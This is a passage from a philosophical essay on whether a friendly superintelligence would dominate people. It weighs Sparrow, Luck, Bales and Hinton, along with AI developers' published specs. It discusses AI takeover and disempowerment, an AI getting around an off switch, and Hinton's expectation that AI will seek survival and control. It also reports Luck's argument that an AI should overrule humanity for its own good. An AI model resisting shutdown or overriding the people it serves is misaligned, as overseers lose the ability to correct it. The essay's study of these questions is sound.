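The second premise comes from the republican view that citizens must be able to overthrow the state as a last resort. For the third, Sparrow relies on writers who worry about AI and expect a superintelligence to outwit any attempt to restrain it. These writers want it to be friendly because they doubt that anything else would protect us.

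The third premise is the easiest to question, because an AI could be very intelligent without being powerful. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that AIs could plausibly control people if they were capable and numerous enough, if people handed them crucial military and economic systems, and if they used those systems to gain wealth, technology and political power. People could refuse to hand the systems over, but an AI would need some of them to protect people. An AI that only advised governments, for example, could not stop a war that they were determined to fight.

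Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when this was in their interest, but a benevolent dictator does that too. It might also ask people what they want and then do it, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for achieving human aims, but he objects that a superintelligence would consult people only as long as it chose to, and they could do nothing if it stopped.

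Finally, the AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. He also expects people to fail Pettit's eyeball test, since they would have reason to please something so much stronger than themselves. Whether they would have that reason depends on how sure they are that the AI is friendly. If they knew it would treat them well however rude they were, they would have no more reason to flatter it than Ruth has to flatter a saint.

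### Would not and could not

Sparrow allows one exception. People could remain free beside an AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such limited desires would be an agent or truly intelligent.

Luck answers the point about agency well. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Even if Sparrow were right that the AI would not be an agent, it is not clear why this would be bad for freedom, since republicans think only agents can dominate. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will of their own. They add that citizens must be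 able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, or it may just pass on the will of whoever made it.

The larger difficulty is deciding what the AI should be unable to want. As with Ruth, an AI that was only incapable of malice could still overrule people for their own good. If it could never want to overrule anyone, it could not protect people from their own choices. An AI looking after a whole population could not protect people from each other either, because restraining someone would mean overruling them.

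| The AI | Can it protect people from themselves and each other? | What prevents it from overruling them? |
|---|---|---|
| Would never choose to harm people | Yes | Only its own will |
| Cannot want to harm people | Yes | Nothing, if it thinks overruling them is good for them |
| Cannot want to overrule people | No | Its design, unless somebody can change it |
| Has an off switch that works whatever it wants | Until someone uses the switch | Whoever holds the switch |

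The third AI could still cure diseases and warn people about floods. For anything more, people would need a switch like the fourth AI's, and Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would find a way around it. If he is wrong, whoever holds the switch has great power over everyone who depends on the AI.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these attributes that God always does what is best. Luck then applies Sparrow's answers to God. God might interfere only for our good, and might consult us before interfering, but we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Luck concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, God would too.

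Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free, and he compares two possible futures to show why.

In both futures, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself. Despite the AI's efforts, people become decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, even though it dominates us. He concludes that we should want *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, which means as much freedom as we can have under a power that would interfere only when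 it was right to do so.

Luck thinks the AI should prevent only some wrongs. It should let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

The comparison with God weakens Sparrow's argument less than it seems to. Swinburne's God cannot want to do wrong, because goodness follows from God's nature, whereas a superintelligence would be friendly only if its makers had succeeded in making it so. God could still overrule people for their own good, and a strict republican has to call that domination. But people don't decide whether God exists, so someone content to live under God can consistently refuse to build a superintelligence that would also be their master.

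Comparing the two futures is a better argument, but it does not show that the AI leaves people free. Luck grants that the AI dominates humanity and argues that the domination is worth it. He is surely right that somebody should stop the attack. But even Mill allowed force to prevent harm to others, and republicans want a state that can restrain aggressors. Republicans object only if nobody controls whoever does the restraining.

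In Luck's example, that control would be dangerous, because a corrupted humanity would use it to switch off the AI before attacking the aliens. Ruth solved a smaller version of this problem by giving Daniel a standing instruction that she could change only with notice. Before becoming decadent, humanity could likewise instruct the AI to prevent unprovoked attacks and to accept changes to that instruction only with a century's notice. The aliens would then be much safer, and the AI would be acting on terms people had set. This works only if the instruction binds the AI whether or not it agrees, which Sparrow doubts anyone could ensure. Still, Luck's example shows only that people should accept limits they cannot lift at once, not that the AI should set them.

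Luck also assumes the AI's judgement is right. Suppose it considers overruling people a thousand times a year and wrongly does so in one case in ten thousand. Over fifty years it would make about five such mistakes, and nobody could reverse them. That might still be better than what people would do to one another without the AI, depending on how serious the mistakes were. But people could not easily find out whether it was better, because the AI might be the only one able to assess its own record. Luck admits he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

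### Whether adults would be like children

Luck cites Gheaus's view that parents may dominate their children a little because the children would lose too much if parents had no such power. He acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. He says he wants to show only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

Parenting shows that a more powerful agent can protect a weaker one without dominating it, but it helps little in deciding whether a superintelligence may do the same. Unlike children, adults living alongside a superintelligence could already manage their own lives and would never grow up to be its equals. There might also be nobody powerful enough to restrain it, as other adults can restrain a parent.

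A superintelligence would not gain authority over people just by being more intelligent, even if the gap were as wide as that between an adult and a child. Daniel may decide for Ella because she falls below a certain level of competence, not because he is cleverer than she is. A brilliant economist is much better with money than Ruth is, but that gives the economist no authority over her savings.

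This reply to the comparison could weaken over time. Bales mentions that widespread AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. Adults who can run their lives today might then need a guardian to deal with banks, courts and employers. But AI would have caused that incompetence, much as the United States helped to cause the weakness that the judges in *Kagama* used to justify its power over the tribes.

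### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks parenting shows how the weaker party could stay in control. In a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said he expected any intelligent AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said developers should give such systems "maternal instincts" rather than try to dominate them. He described a mother "being controlled by her baby" as the only case we know of in which the less intelligent party is in charge.

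A baby influences its mother when its crying gets her out of bed at three in the morning. To see whether it controls her, we can ask what would happen if they wanted different things. She gives the baby milk when it cries for milk, but she doesn't let it have a battery it reaches for. She decides which of its wishes to grant based on what she thinks is good for it. If she stopped caring, she could ignore its crying.

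A baby is cared for mostly because of its mother's disposition, and it has very little control over her. Babies whose mothers do not care for them depend on relatives, doctors, neighbours and the police, who can intervene because they are about as powerful as the mother. If a superintelligence stopped caring about people, there might be nobody powerful enough to intervene, unless other AI systems took people's side.

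Hinton could answer that a strong enough instinct is a kind of control. If a mother cannot bear to ignore her baby's crying, she resembles a person with a phobia, whom Pettit does not count as having the power to interfere. But Hinton said that *most* of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of their instinct, because they would not want us to die. This suggests that they could, and that a few might. A mother who cannot ignore her baby's crying can also still put it to bed against its will.

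His proposal makes more sense as a way for people to survive than as a way for them to stay free. In June 2025 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and given that risk, an AI that cared about people would be far better than one that did not. A good mother also wants her child to become independent. An AI that wanted the same for people might try to hand its power back, but it would have to find somebody able to hold that power.

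### Whether powerful AI must disempower people

Sparrow is concerned with what an AI could do to people. Bales calls this *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and distinguishes it from *power-to*, the ability to do a broad range of things.

Only some kinds of power require someone else to lose power. If one person dominates another, the dominated person loses power. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while her patients live longer. Writers who expect AI systems to seek power usually argue that money, technology and resources are useful for almost any goal. Bales points out that this argument is about power-to, the ability to achieve goals, so it does not directly show that people would lose power.

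A superintelligent AI might take land or energy that people need, or use its wealth to control them. How much people lose depends partly on how ambitious the AI's goals are. An AI asked to judge one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might keep seeking more.

An AI also has less reason to control people if it neither needs their labour nor fears them. Bales therefore thinks it would have the most reason to rule when it was strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force. But these arguments are about AI systems that do not care about human flourishing. A friendly protector could have a further reason to rule if it thought people needed it to.

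The distinction between power-to and power over others helps with protection, because work such as developing a vaccine or strengthening a sea wall takes power-to but need not give the protector power over anybody. An AI confined to such work could make people much safer without dominating them. But if it became rich and indispensable by doing this work, it could gain power over them even if it never wanted it. Bales thinks this kind of domination, in which the power is held but not used, is likely if AI systems become as powerful as the pessimists expect, though he takes no position on whether Sparrow is right about how much it matters.

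He notes that this might not happen if some AI systems cared about people and others did not, because they could then set up institutions that limit one another's power over humans. Like Ruth's co-guardians, these systems would reduce the risk of abuse, but people would still depend on enough of them remaining willing to help.

Bales also describes a loss that could happen even if AI systems were kind, which he calls *disenfranchisement*. People might keep the Earth and live well on it, with nobody interfering in their daily lives, while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and decided the direction of civilization as a whole. Bales adds that if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be just for them to have more say. But that would not mean we should want to create such a situation.

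### What developers say about human agency

The companies building the most capable AI systems publish descriptions of how they want those systems to treat people. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganized this guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

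The new text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that he could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. In effect, OpenAI rejects the imagined consent that Dworkin used to defend some paternalism. If Ruth's bank replaced Daniel with a model that behaved this way, the model could warn her about the restaurant but would then pay the 80,000.

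OpenAI does not want an AI like the one in Luck's second future either. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models have firm safety limits, so they should refuse to help with an atrocity, but that is different from taking control to prevent one.

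According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the update also has a section on oversight, which requires models to remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. These are aims, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

Anthropic calls its own description of how its Claude models should behave a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A republican would be uneasy about an AI whose good behaviour rested on character alone. But in the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asked Claude to put human oversight above its other values for now. Claude may object to requests or refuse them, even from Anthropic, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. If the people directing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic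 makes the final decision through its official processes.

Both companies therefore want humans to be able to check the AI, but the companies control the most important checks. Suppose the bank tells its OpenAI model to hold every payment over 10,000 for a week. Ruth can direct the model only within the bank's limits, and the bank must stay within OpenAI's, so she cannot cancel the delay. She also has no vote when OpenAI revises its rules, even on changes she might welcome. In October, for example, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling side effects from the highest level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can.

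Developers have good reason not to let every user correct or shut down a model for everyone else, since some users are fraudsters. Publishing the rules helps, because outsiders can compare them with what the models do. But if nobody outside the company can enforce the rules, Ruth has to rely on the company to keep its word, as Harriet Taylor had to rely on Mill. If an AI always obeyed its developer, the developer might be people's master even though the AI would not be.

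Respecting people's decisions may also not be enough to preserve their ability to make them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations to see how often Claude undermined users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appeared to be increasing. Daniel could wear down Ruth's confidence by checking her sums, and an assistant that always has an answer ready might do the same to its users without overruling them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking for the problem, but it was examining its own product.

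### Domination by the AI people already use

Hamilton argues that domination by AI already exists, even without a superintelligence. He thinks advertising and social media algorithms give companies unaccountable power over what people see, and so over what they think and do. He imagines a man shopping online for an engagement ring who uses a private browser so that advertisements will not give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do.

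That example is weak, since the man can protect himself with a few clicks and no basic liberty is at stake. Showing him a different selection of posts also may not count as interference if he can still look up the others. Hamilton acknowledges research that eases some fears that these algorithms make people more extreme. His political cases are more serious. The social network X restricted some posts at the Turkish government's request before an important election, and Turkish voters could not hold its executives to account.

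Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, makes a similar argument about AI in sectors such as health care and public administration. The people who develop and deploy these systems make decisions that affect everyone else. The systems are often too opaque for anyone to tell who is responsible for an error, and those affected can rarely challenge the result. For Maas, as for Hamilton, the power belongs to people and companies, so better explanations from the software would not be enough without changes to the surrounding laws and economic arrangements.

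Hamilton argues that users can't easily leave, because avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, including much that people need for work. Leaving also doesn't protect anyone from the effect of these systems on other voters. Ruth could delete all her accounts and still live under a government elected partly because of what her neighbours saw in their feeds.
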